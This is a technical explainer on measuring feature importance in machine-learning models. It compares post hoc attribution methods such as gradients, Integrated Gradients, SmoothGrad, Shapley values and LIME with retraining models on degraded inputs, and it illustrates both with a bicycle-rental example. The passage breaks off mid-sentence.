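# Measuring which inputs matter to a model: post hoc attribution and training on degraded inputs

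## What does it mean for an input to matter to a model?

A machine-learning model turns inputs into a prediction. It might use the pixels of a photograph to name an object, or a patient's measurements to estimate the probability of disease. Research on feature importance, also called variable importance, tries to score how much each input matters. Engineers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and biologists use them to decide which genes to study in the laboratory.

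Researchers measure how much an input matters to a model in two broad ways. Post hoc attribution takes a finished model and scores each input component (one pixel, one word, one column of a table), either from the model's gradients or by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Researchers can also train models on degraded inputs, with some of the information deleted, scrambled or blurred, and measure how much worse those models predict. The two approaches often rank the same inputs differently, partly because "importance" has several meanings and a method that measures one may not measure the others.

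### Models, losses and gradients

Suppose a city wants to predict how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour, using the hour of the day, the temperature and the season. A model for this task is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Under squared error, a common choice, a prediction of 400 rentals when the true number was 370 has a loss of 30² = 900. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss on a set of past examples is low. Because a model can fit chance patterns in those examples, analysts judge it by its average loss on a test set, which is made up of examples not used in training.

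*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 731 days of data to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 inputs, including temperature, season and wind speed. Its model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The model's typical error on the test set was 623 rentals a day (root mean squared error), and it accounted for about 90% of the variation in demand.

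A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result changes as that number changes. Training a neural network uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, since the slopes show which way to adjust them. Attribution methods use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its inputs, with the parameters fixed. If the predicted rentals go up by 10 for every extra degree, the gradient with respect to temperature is 10 at that point.

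### Sensitivity, contribution and predictive value

A very simple trained model might start from 50 rentals for any hour, add 150 in commuting hours, and add 10 for each degree above 5 °C until 25 °C, after which extra warmth makes no difference (the numbers are invented). It receives the season as an input but gives it no weight. For 8 a.m. on a 30 °C summer day, it predicts 50 + 150 + 200 = 400 rentals. How much did the temperature matter?

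One answer is that the temperature did not matter at all. The model's response to temperature is flat at 30 °C, so a slightly warmer or cooler morning would leave the prediction at 400. This answer treats importance as *sensitivity*, which is how far the output moves when the component changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the sensitivity map, which is based on this meaning, for networks that classify images. The paper starts from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any particular image $I_0$, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score at $I_0$. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative has a large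 effect on the score.

Another answer is 200 rentals, because the model would have predicted 200 instead of 400 had the morning been at 5 °C. This is the component's *contribution*, the amount of this prediction it accounts for relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the component's absence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defined attribution as assigning each component $x_i$ of an input $x$ a contribution $a_i$ relative to a baseline $x'$. They justified the baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For image networks they suggested a black image as the baseline. They also gave the example of a one-variable network that, like the bicycle model, has a flat stretch. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from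 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, but the contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is 1.

But the answer depends on the baseline. The temperature contributed nothing to the 400 against a baseline of 25 °C, but 100 against a baseline of 15 °C. Sarpong and Commey (2026) listed common baselines in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of post hoc methods (all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, a blurred copy of the image). They argued that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, so anyone who reports a score should also report the baseline used.

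Both answers assume a fixed model. A forecaster deciding whether to pay for a thermometer has a different problem, because without one the city would train a new model on the hour and the season. Suppose the original model has an average squared error of 900 on the test set and the new one has 1,600. The typical error has risen from 30 rentals to 40, and that increase is the temperature's *predictive value*, which is how much worse a model must predict if it is trained with less of the component. The original model would do far worse than the new one if its temperature reading were fixed at 5 °C, since it would then be off by 200 rentals on every hot day. The new model can raise its predictions to suit typical weather and use the season, which carries some of the same information.

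Predictive value is the sense in which an input component *constrains* a model. Sensitivity and contribution describe what one model does with a component. Predictive value describes a limit on what models can do without it, and it is the quantity that training on degraded inputs measures. For removal of a whole component $j$, the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score puts it as a difference of two expected losses:

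$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $Y$ the true outcome, $\hat f$ the model trained on all the components $X$, and $\hat f_{-j}$ the model trained on everything except $j$.

An input can be removed partially. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, trained a network on bicycle data that included the hour of the day, and penalized it for every bit of information it used about each of 12 components. With about two bits in total, the network could distinguish commuting times from the middle of the night and from the rest of the day, and could roughly separate hot from cold, but it used no information about the season. When allowed more information, it began to distinguish winter from the warmer seasons. So a component can be useless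 at one level of detail and useful at another, and a method that only keeps or deletes whole components would hide this.

None of the three quantities is a causal effect on the world. A model may predict 200 more rentals because a morning is warm, but this does not show that 200 people would have stayed at home in the cold, since warm mornings may differ from cold ones in other ways. Sarpong and Commey noted that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

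### One example or many, one model or the data

The 200 rentals belong to a single morning. A score like this, which concerns one example, is *local*. A *global* score, such as the increase in average test loss, covers a whole dataset. Scores also differ in whether they describe a model or the data it was trained on. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical user for each of the four combinations.

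| | One example (local) | A whole dataset (global) |
|---|---|---|
| **About a model** | A customer wants to know why a bank's model led to a refusal of credit | An engineer checks which inputs a model depends on, to find bugs or security weaknesses |
| **About the data** | A patient's doctor wants to know where in a CT scan the tumour is | A scientist wants to know which genes are related to a disease |

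Sensitivity maps and baseline contributions belong in the upper left. Analysts often average them over many examples to get a global score, but averaging can mislead. With a baseline of 15 °C, temperature pushes the bicycle predictions up on warm days and down on cold ones, and over a year the two could cancel to an average near zero although the model uses temperature all the time. (Averaging the sizes of the contributions, without their signs, avoids this particular problem.)

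Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, tried to connect all four cells with a set of rules. One rule was that global values and scores should be averages of local ones. Another was that if a model predicts perfectly, its scores should match those of the data. The first rule contradicted the axioms behind one established global score. The second, combined with the axioms behind the Shapley value (a component's average contribution over all orders in which components can be added), held only if every score was zero. Their proof for the second rule used duplicated inputs, such as height in both centimetres and inches, of which a model may use just one. They also found no existing method for the lower left cell. Why one particular person had a stroke is a causal question about an individual, and such questions are notoriously hard to settle.

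Which score is useful depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent components. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known components, while the observational version infers them from the known components. On a dataset of loans, the researchers reset hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring components to average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ordered the components by interventional score. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational scores identified more of those 40. In a third dataset, on mortality, the observational version gave credit to body mass index, which was never an input to the model.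 Crediting an unused input is an error for an applicant who wants to change a bank's decision, but it may show a scientist a relationship worth investigating.

A single good model is an unreliable guide to the data, because another model may predict equally well from different inputs. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) defined a model's reliance on a component of its input as its expected loss with that component scrambled, divided by its expected loss without scrambling. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They proposed reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given class whose loss is close to that of a good reference model. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the component.

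Training new models comes closer to measuring a fact about the data, but the result still depends on the learning algorithm. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, distinguished three things a score can describe: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Refitting on repeated samples describes the learning algorithm, showing how much models of this kind depend on the component. Describing the data-generating process requires the best possible predictor, which nobody has, so an analyst must approximate it with the strongest models available.

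Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, worked out how large the remaining gap is. They called a score *extrinsic* if it belongs to fitted models and *intrinsic* if it belongs to the population. The intrinsic importance of a component is the lowest expected loss achievable without it minus the lowest achievable with it, which can never be negative. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) had already required that no particular prediction algorithm should enter the definition of such a measure. For squared error the gap has an exact form:

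$$\text{extrinsic} - \text{intrinsic} = \lVert f_{-j} - f^*_{-j} \rVert^2 - \lVert f - f^* \rVert^2$$

The starred functions are the best possible predictors, and each term is the mean squared distance between a fitted model and its ideal. In the bicycle example, suppose the best possible losses were 880 with temperature and 1,500 without. The intrinsic importance is then 620. The fitted models' losses, 900 and 1,600, are 20 and 100 above the best possible, so the measured importance of 700 is too high by 80. A badly trained reduced model makes a component look more important, and a badly trained full model makes it look less important.

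### Entropy, bits and mutual information

Rentals are a convenient unit for bicycles, but they do not carry over to photographs or genes. Information theory supplies a common one. The *entropy* of an uncertain outcome is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

and its unit is the *bit*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome with four equally likely values has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads is usually right.

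*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another: $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight and reports the result, correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces your uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would carry the full bit if your friend were always right, and none if your friend guessed at random.

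Mutual information is directly linked to predictive value under log loss (also known as cross-entropy), the standard loss for classification. A prediction that gave probability $p$ to what actually happened has a loss of $-\log_2 p$. Without the report, the best forecast for the coin is 50% each way, and its loss is always 1 bit. With the report, the best forecast gives 90% to the side the friend named, and its average loss is 0.47 bits. The report's predictive value is the difference, 0.53 bits, which equals its mutual information with the coin. When there are other inputs, a component's predictive value is the information it adds to what the others already supply. Predictive value and information are equal in this way for ideal predictors. A real model may not be able to extract everything an input contains, and the part that a given class of models can use is called usable information.

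Information about an outcome cannot always be assigned to single components of the input. Ewald and colleagues gave the example of two independent fair coins and an outcome that depends on whether they differ. Either coin alone has zero mutual information with the outcome, but the two together determine it completely. A model that has both coins therefore loses one full bit of information about the outcome if either is removed.

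### Distribution shift

Much of the dispute between the two approaches is about what happens when a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data used to test it. For example, if a bicycle model is trained in one city and applied in a much hotter one, its errors there may have little to do with how it works in the first city.

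Post hoc methods that alter inputs can themselves create a distribution shift. Permutation importance shuffles one component's values among the examples and records how much a fixed model's loss rises. Shuffling the temperatures in a year of bicycle data would give some January nights a reading of 30 °C. Burk and colleagues pointed out that shuffling breaks the component's links with the other inputs as well as with the outcome, so it can produce combinations that never occur. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same worry about tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels of an image. The network's score might fall simply because its training data contained nothing like the altered image. They concluded that such tests could not distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or a side effect of the alteration.

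A model trained and tested without temperature readings avoids this mismatch, because its test inputs are of the same kind as its training inputs. But its parameters differ from the original model's, and its test loss does not indicate how the original arrived at 400 rentals for that summer morning.

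## How do post hoc methods score the inputs of a trained model?

Post hoc methods score inputs by using gradients or by altering the inputs. Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, and they don't work on a random forest because its output changes in jumps and is flat in between. Alteration methods work on any model that returns predictions, including one whose internals a company keeps secret.

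In the formulas below, $f$ is the output under study and $x$ is an input with $d$ components. For an image classifier, $f$ is usually the score for one class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

### Gradients at the input

The sensitivity map scores component $i$ by the slope at the input:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A single backward pass through a neural network computes all of these slopes. The pass runs from the output layer to the input layer, and is also used in training. Simonyan and colleagues found the maps good enough to use as the starting point for an algorithm that outlines objects, without training a separate network to do the outlining.

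The appearance of a gradient map also depends on how it is drawn. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer maps by drawing only the size of the gradient and ignoring its sign. The sign means little in photographs because it can depend on the background. For example, brightening a white ball against a dark background raises the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball against a bright background lowers it. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the others, which can leave most of the map almost black. Capping the values at the 99th percentile fixed this.

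A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the component's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f(x) / \partial x_i$. In a linear model, where the output is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, this product is exactly the amount that component $i$ adds to the output. The method is therefore meant to measure each component's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, rather than the output's sensitivity to that component. In a non-linear model, the products need not sum to the output.

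Smilkov and colleagues pointed out two side effects of the multiplication. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The multiplication can also make a sharp edge in the picture appear in the scores, even if the gradient has no sharp edge there.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both methods fail on the one-variable network from the previous section, which has a flat stretch:

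$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The slope is 1 up to $x = 1$ and 0 beyond it, so at $x = 2$ both methods give a score of 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. This problem, called *saturation*, also affects large networks. Once the score for "zebra" has levelled off, the gradient can be tiny at the stripes that raised it.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients to solve this. The method averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input, then multiplies by the distance the component has moved:

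$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½ and the score is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the full change in the output. In the bicycle model from the previous section, the slope between 5 °C and 30 °C is 10 for 20 of the 25 degrees, so the average slope is 8 and the temperature's score is $25 \times 8 = 200$ rentals.

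Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. In the saturation example, five points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. A single point at the input itself gives 0, because the method is then the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

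Integrated Gradients has a property called *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The proof takes one line. The total change in $f$ along the path is the integral of its rate of change, and the chain rule splits that rate into one term per component:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

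Completeness gives the scores a unit, lets users check whether they have taken enough points, and lets them add scores together. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, while unbonded pairs contributed −3%. In a network that classified questions, the scores showed that the word "charles" was wrongly pushing the network towards classifying questions as yes-or-no.

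Any path from the baseline to the input that never doubles back gives scores that add up correctly, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line using axioms, which are rules that a method must always obey. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, however they are built (*implementation invariance*). A component with no effect on the function should score zero, a rule that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls *dummy*. Only methods based on paths satisfy these two axioms together with completeness and a rule about adding networks together. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two components with identical roles and identical values. Methods that average over several paths can also satisfy all of the axioms,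 as the Shapley value does.

### The baseline problem

The scores add up correctly for any baseline, so completeness is no basis for choosing one. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each component ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), the first component doesn't change, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct, but the (0, 0) baseline compares the input with having neither component, while the (1, 0) baseline compares it with having only the first.

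Sundararajan and colleagues gave two criteria for a good baseline. The model's output for it should be close to zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself, and it should carry no signal. The second criterion is needed because someone could imperceptibly adjust a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and scores measured from that image would partly reflect the microscope. Their black image meets both criteria for vision networks. For text, they recommended replacing the lists of numbers that represent the words with zeros, though no real sentence is represented that way.

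Sarpong and Commey concluded that an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images. Since the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, so the black ball disappears again. They preferred a blurred copy of the image or the average image. In work they cited, zero and average baselines gave most components scores of opposite sign for the same model and input.

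Expected Gradients, which is closely related to GradientSHAP, reduces the dependence on a single baseline by drawing many baselines at random from the data and averaging the resulting scores. This in effect compares the input with a typical example, which is reasonable for a bank customer but is still a choice of baseline. Blur Integrated Gradients changes the path as well as the baseline, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpening it.

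### SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Saturation is not the only weakness of raw gradients. They can also fluctuate wildly over tiny distances. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed sharply. They suggested that the speckle in sensitivity maps comes largely from such fluctuations. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the maps:

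$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The user chooses the number of copies and the noise level $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues got the best results with $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knew the correct map for any image. The maps looked more coherent, but they may not describe the network any better.

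SmoothGrad adds this noise only at test time, to find the average slope of the trained network's function in a small region around one image. For each noisy copy, the program runs the network forwards and backwards to get a map, but it never computes a loss or updates a parameter. The network therefore cannot adapt to the noise, for instance by relying more on broad shapes that survive it. If it did, the map would describe a different function from the original. Smilkov and colleagues tried training with noise as a separate experiment. This also made the maps cleaner, and the cleanest maps came from using noise both in training and at test time.

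SmoothGrad still estimates sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey showed that the average of the signed gradients equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model. Averaging over a small neighbourhood does little to correct for saturation. In the example above, with $x = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, fewer than one in a hundred noisy copies falls below 1, where the slope is not zero, so the SmoothGrad score is about 0.006, compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients.

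Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, disputed that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They wrote SmoothGrad as the original gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and found no term that corresponded to smoothing. But a Gaussian average of any smooth function expands into a series of this kind, so their formula is compatible with the blurred-model account. Their series also requires a function with many derivatives, whereas most image networks consist of linear pieces joined at sharp corners.

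Noise can also push a pixel outside the range of valid values, for example to a brightness below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traced part of the remaining speckle to such values, and in one experiment put the share of this noise as high as 12.6%.

Two variants summarise the same set of noisy maps in different ways. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the slopes, and VarGrad takes their variance:

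$$\mathrm{SG}^2_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \epsilon_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{VG}_i(x) = \mathrm{SG}^2_i(x) - \big(\mathrm{SG}_i(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose that one pixel has a slope of 3 in every noisy copy, while another alternates between 3 and −3. SmoothGrad gives them 3 and 0, SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 9, and VarGrad gives them 0 and 9. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore measures the typical size of the sensitivity, whatever its sign. VarGrad measures how much the sensitivity varies nearby, which is a different matter. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so VarGrad would score all of its components at zero, however large their weights. (Some descriptions of SmoothGrad take absolute values before averaging. That version would give both pixels 3, and it is no longer the gradient of any blurred model.)

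### Methods that change the backward pass

Several methods work backwards through a neural network but replace the ordinary gradient calculation with other rules. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution discard negative values along the way to emphasise evidence for a class. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same.

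DeepLIFT and LRP both aim to measure contribution, and they use a baseline or a conserved total to avoid the problem of saturation. But their scores may depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different scores from both methods.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer contains coarse grids that each show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting map is smoother than a sensitivity map, but it scores regions instead of pixels, and its scores do not add up to the prediction.

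### Occlusion and permutation importance

The simplest alteration method is occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to find which parts of a scene an image classifier relied on. A program covers one patch $P$ of the image, records the new output, moves the patch and repeats:

$$\phi_P(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P})$$

Here $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with the patch covered. The score measures the patch's contribution, and it again depends on the baseline, which in this case is whatever fills the patch. A grey square, a blur and a sample of plausible background can each give a different score.

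Occlusion scores also depend on the size of the patch. A network might output 1 if a picture contains a dog's ear or a dog's nose, and 0 otherwise. If a picture contains both, covering only one of them leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores each at zero even though the output depends only on these two features. A patch large enough to cover both would score 1.

Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, traced it to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. For a dataset of $n$ examples, the score of component $j$ is the increase in average loss after shuffling:

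$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The term $x_i^{(j)}$ is example $i$ with its value of component $j$ taken from another example. Suppose the bicycle dataset contained two mornings, one at 30 °C with 390 rentals and one at 5 °C with 210. The model predicts 400 and 200, so each prediction is off by 10 and the average squared error is 100. Swapping the two temperatures swaps the predictions. Each is now off by 190, and the average squared error is 36,100. The importance of temperature is the increase, 36,000.

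Permutation importance requires the true answers as well as the model's outputs, and the user chooses the loss and the dataset. It measures how much a component of the input contributes to the accuracy of a fixed model. This is easy to confuse with the component's predictive value, because both are measured as increases in loss.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many different combinations of components, then fits a simple model to the results. The user first divides the input into units, such as words or patches of an image. A mask $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which units stay and which ones the program replaces. The program collects the outputs $f(x_z)$ for many masks, and finds the simple model $g$ that minimises

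$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for masks that leave the input closer to the original. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps $g$ simple, usually by limiting it to a few units. If $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the scores, and each one estimates a unit's contribution, averaged over partly hidden versions of the input.

The scores can depend heavily on the weights. The picture of the dog has four possible masks, and the output is 1 for all of them except the one that hides both the ear and the nose. With equal weights and no penalty, the best-fitting line gives the ear and the nose ½ each. But if the weights fall off so steeply that the fully hidden picture hardly counts, a constant fits almost perfectly, because the other three outputs are all 1, and both scores are close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues made the similar criticism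 that the region LIME explores may not extend beyond the flat part of the function.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, it starts with nothing known about the input, reveals the components one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes as each arrives. A component's score is its average change over all possible orders:

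$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all components, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the components in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ arrive before $i$. In the dog picture, whichever of the ear and the nose arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each scores ½.

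Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values add up to the whole change in the output, but the two methods can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1. The Shapley value gives each component ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from their baseline values. The methods define a fair share differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues accepted that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

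A model cannot run on half an input, so the user has to decide how to compute $v(S)$. The interventional and observational versions in the previous section are two ways to do this. They are also known as *marginal* replacement, which ignores the known components, and *conditional* replacement, which draws on them:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

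Here $\bar S$ is the set of missing components. Marginal and conditional replacement give different scores for the bicycle model, which uses temperature and ignores the season. Suppose half of all mornings are summer mornings at 30 °C, with a prediction of 400, and half are winter mornings at 5 °C, with a prediction of 200. The average is 300, so on a summer morning there are 100 extra rentals to divide between the two inputs. With marginal replacement, revealing the season never changes the expected output, so temperature scores 100 and the season 0. With conditional replacement, revealing that it is summer also reveals the temperature, so the expected output rises to 400. Whichever input is revealed first gets the full 100, so each scores 50 when averaged over the two orders.

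Sarpong and Commey described a long-running dispute over conditional and marginal replacement. Critics of conditional replacement argue that it confuses association with how the model works. Critics of marginal replacement object that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as a summer morning at 5 °C. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey advised reporting the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional version where the links between components are meaningful. The marginal version is better suited to questions about the model than to questions about the data.

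Mase and colleagues proposed a third option, *cohort Shapley*, which uses only real cases. To find the value of knowing a defendant's age, for example, the method averages the predictions for defendants of a similar age. The user must define "similar" but needs only past predictions, not the model itself. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending, and scored the importance of race even though race was not an input. They regarded that as an advantage, though they acknowledged that crediting an unused variable is controversial.

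An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 components. Software packages therefore take shortcuts, many of which go by the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations):

- Permutation sampling averages over a random selection of orders.
- KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular set of weights, under which the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the program uses every mask. With 10 components, a mask that keeps one of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014.
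- TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly for models made of decision trees, and offers a version of either replacement rule.

### Optimised masks

Instead of testing many masks and averaging, a program can search for the single most damaging one. Let $m_i$ be the degree to which the mask deletes component $i$, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully replaced). The search minimises

$$f(x_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i + \mu\, \mathrm{TV}(m)$$

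The first term is the output for the altered image. The second penalizes every deletion, so the mask stays small. The third penalizes total variation ($\mathrm{TV}$), which is how much the mask changes between neighbouring pixels, to discourage scattered dots. The search usually uses gradients. Because the search estimates the joint contribution of a region, it can find combinations that occlusion misses.

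The result depends on the penalty $\lambda$ for each deleted component. If the ear and the nose in the picture of the dog each count as one component, deleting both lowers the output by 1 and adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. The best mask therefore deletes both if $\lambda$ is below ½ and nothing if it is above ½. A later version called *extremal perturbations* avoids this dependence on $\lambda$ by fixing the area of the mask in advance. The user still has to choose what to put in the deleted region. Some methods generate realistic content with a second model, and a method related to mask optimisation adds noise inside the trained network instead of covering the image.

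RISE needs only the model's outputs. It runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies that leave it visible.

### What each method needs and estimates

| Method | Needs | The user chooses | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | Gradients | Output to study, sign or size | Sensitivity |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | Output to study (baseline fixed at zero) | Contribution, exact only for linear models |
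| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Baseline, number of points | Contribution |
| SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradients | Noise level, number of copies | Sensitivity, averaged near the input |
| VarGrad | Gradients | Noise level, number of copies | Variation in sensitivity near the input |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Patch size, replacement | Contribution |
| Permutation importance | Outputs and true answers | Loss, dataset | Contribution to a fixed model's accuracy |
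| LIME | Outputs | Units, replacement, weights, penalty | Contribution, averaged over masks |
| Shapley values | Outputs | Marginal or conditional replacement, number of samples | Contribution, averaged over orders |
| Optimised masks | Outputs, usually gradients | Replacement, penalties or area | Joint contribution of a region |

No method in the table estimates predictive value, because none trains a model on less information. The differences in the last column explain much of the disagreement among post hoc methods. Sarpong and Commey cited a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argued that such a disagreement is informative about the model only if the two methods use the same baseline, path and way of replacing missing components.

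### Methods in current use

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, and they remain the standard ones. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, whose literature searches ended in April 2025, lists TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as the preferred methods for tabular data. For images, it lists Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM and its descendants, RISE, and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions. For text, it lists Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, and a method that combines a network's attention weights across its layers. Permutation importance is absent only because the survey covers explanations of single predictions.

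In *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025) trained networks to estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter. They then applied sensitivity maps, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP using the Captum software library. The last two gave very similar maps, while the sensitivity maps were noisier and less conclusive. The researchers used Integrated Gradients for the rest of the study because they judged it the best balance of clarity, mathematical soundness and computational efficiency.

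Sarpong and Commey named no preferred method for large language models and called attribution for them largely an open problem. Gradients take a lot of computation in models that large, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. It is also unclear whether to score word fragments, phrases or whole documents.

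## What does training a model without an input measure?

Training a model without one component of its input measures how much that component improves the model's predictions beyond what the other components can provide.

### Leaving one component out or keeping only one

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores, which compare the errors of models fitted with and without an input. The method works with any learning algorithm. The scores are meaningful even for a model that describes the data badly, because they depend only on prediction errors.

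The two fitted models stand in for two ideal ones, so the target of LOCO is the component's intrinsic importance. *Marginal importance* instead compares component $j$ alone with no inputs at all. If $R^*_S$ is the lowest expected loss, or *risk*, that any model can achieve using only the components in the set $S$, the two targets are

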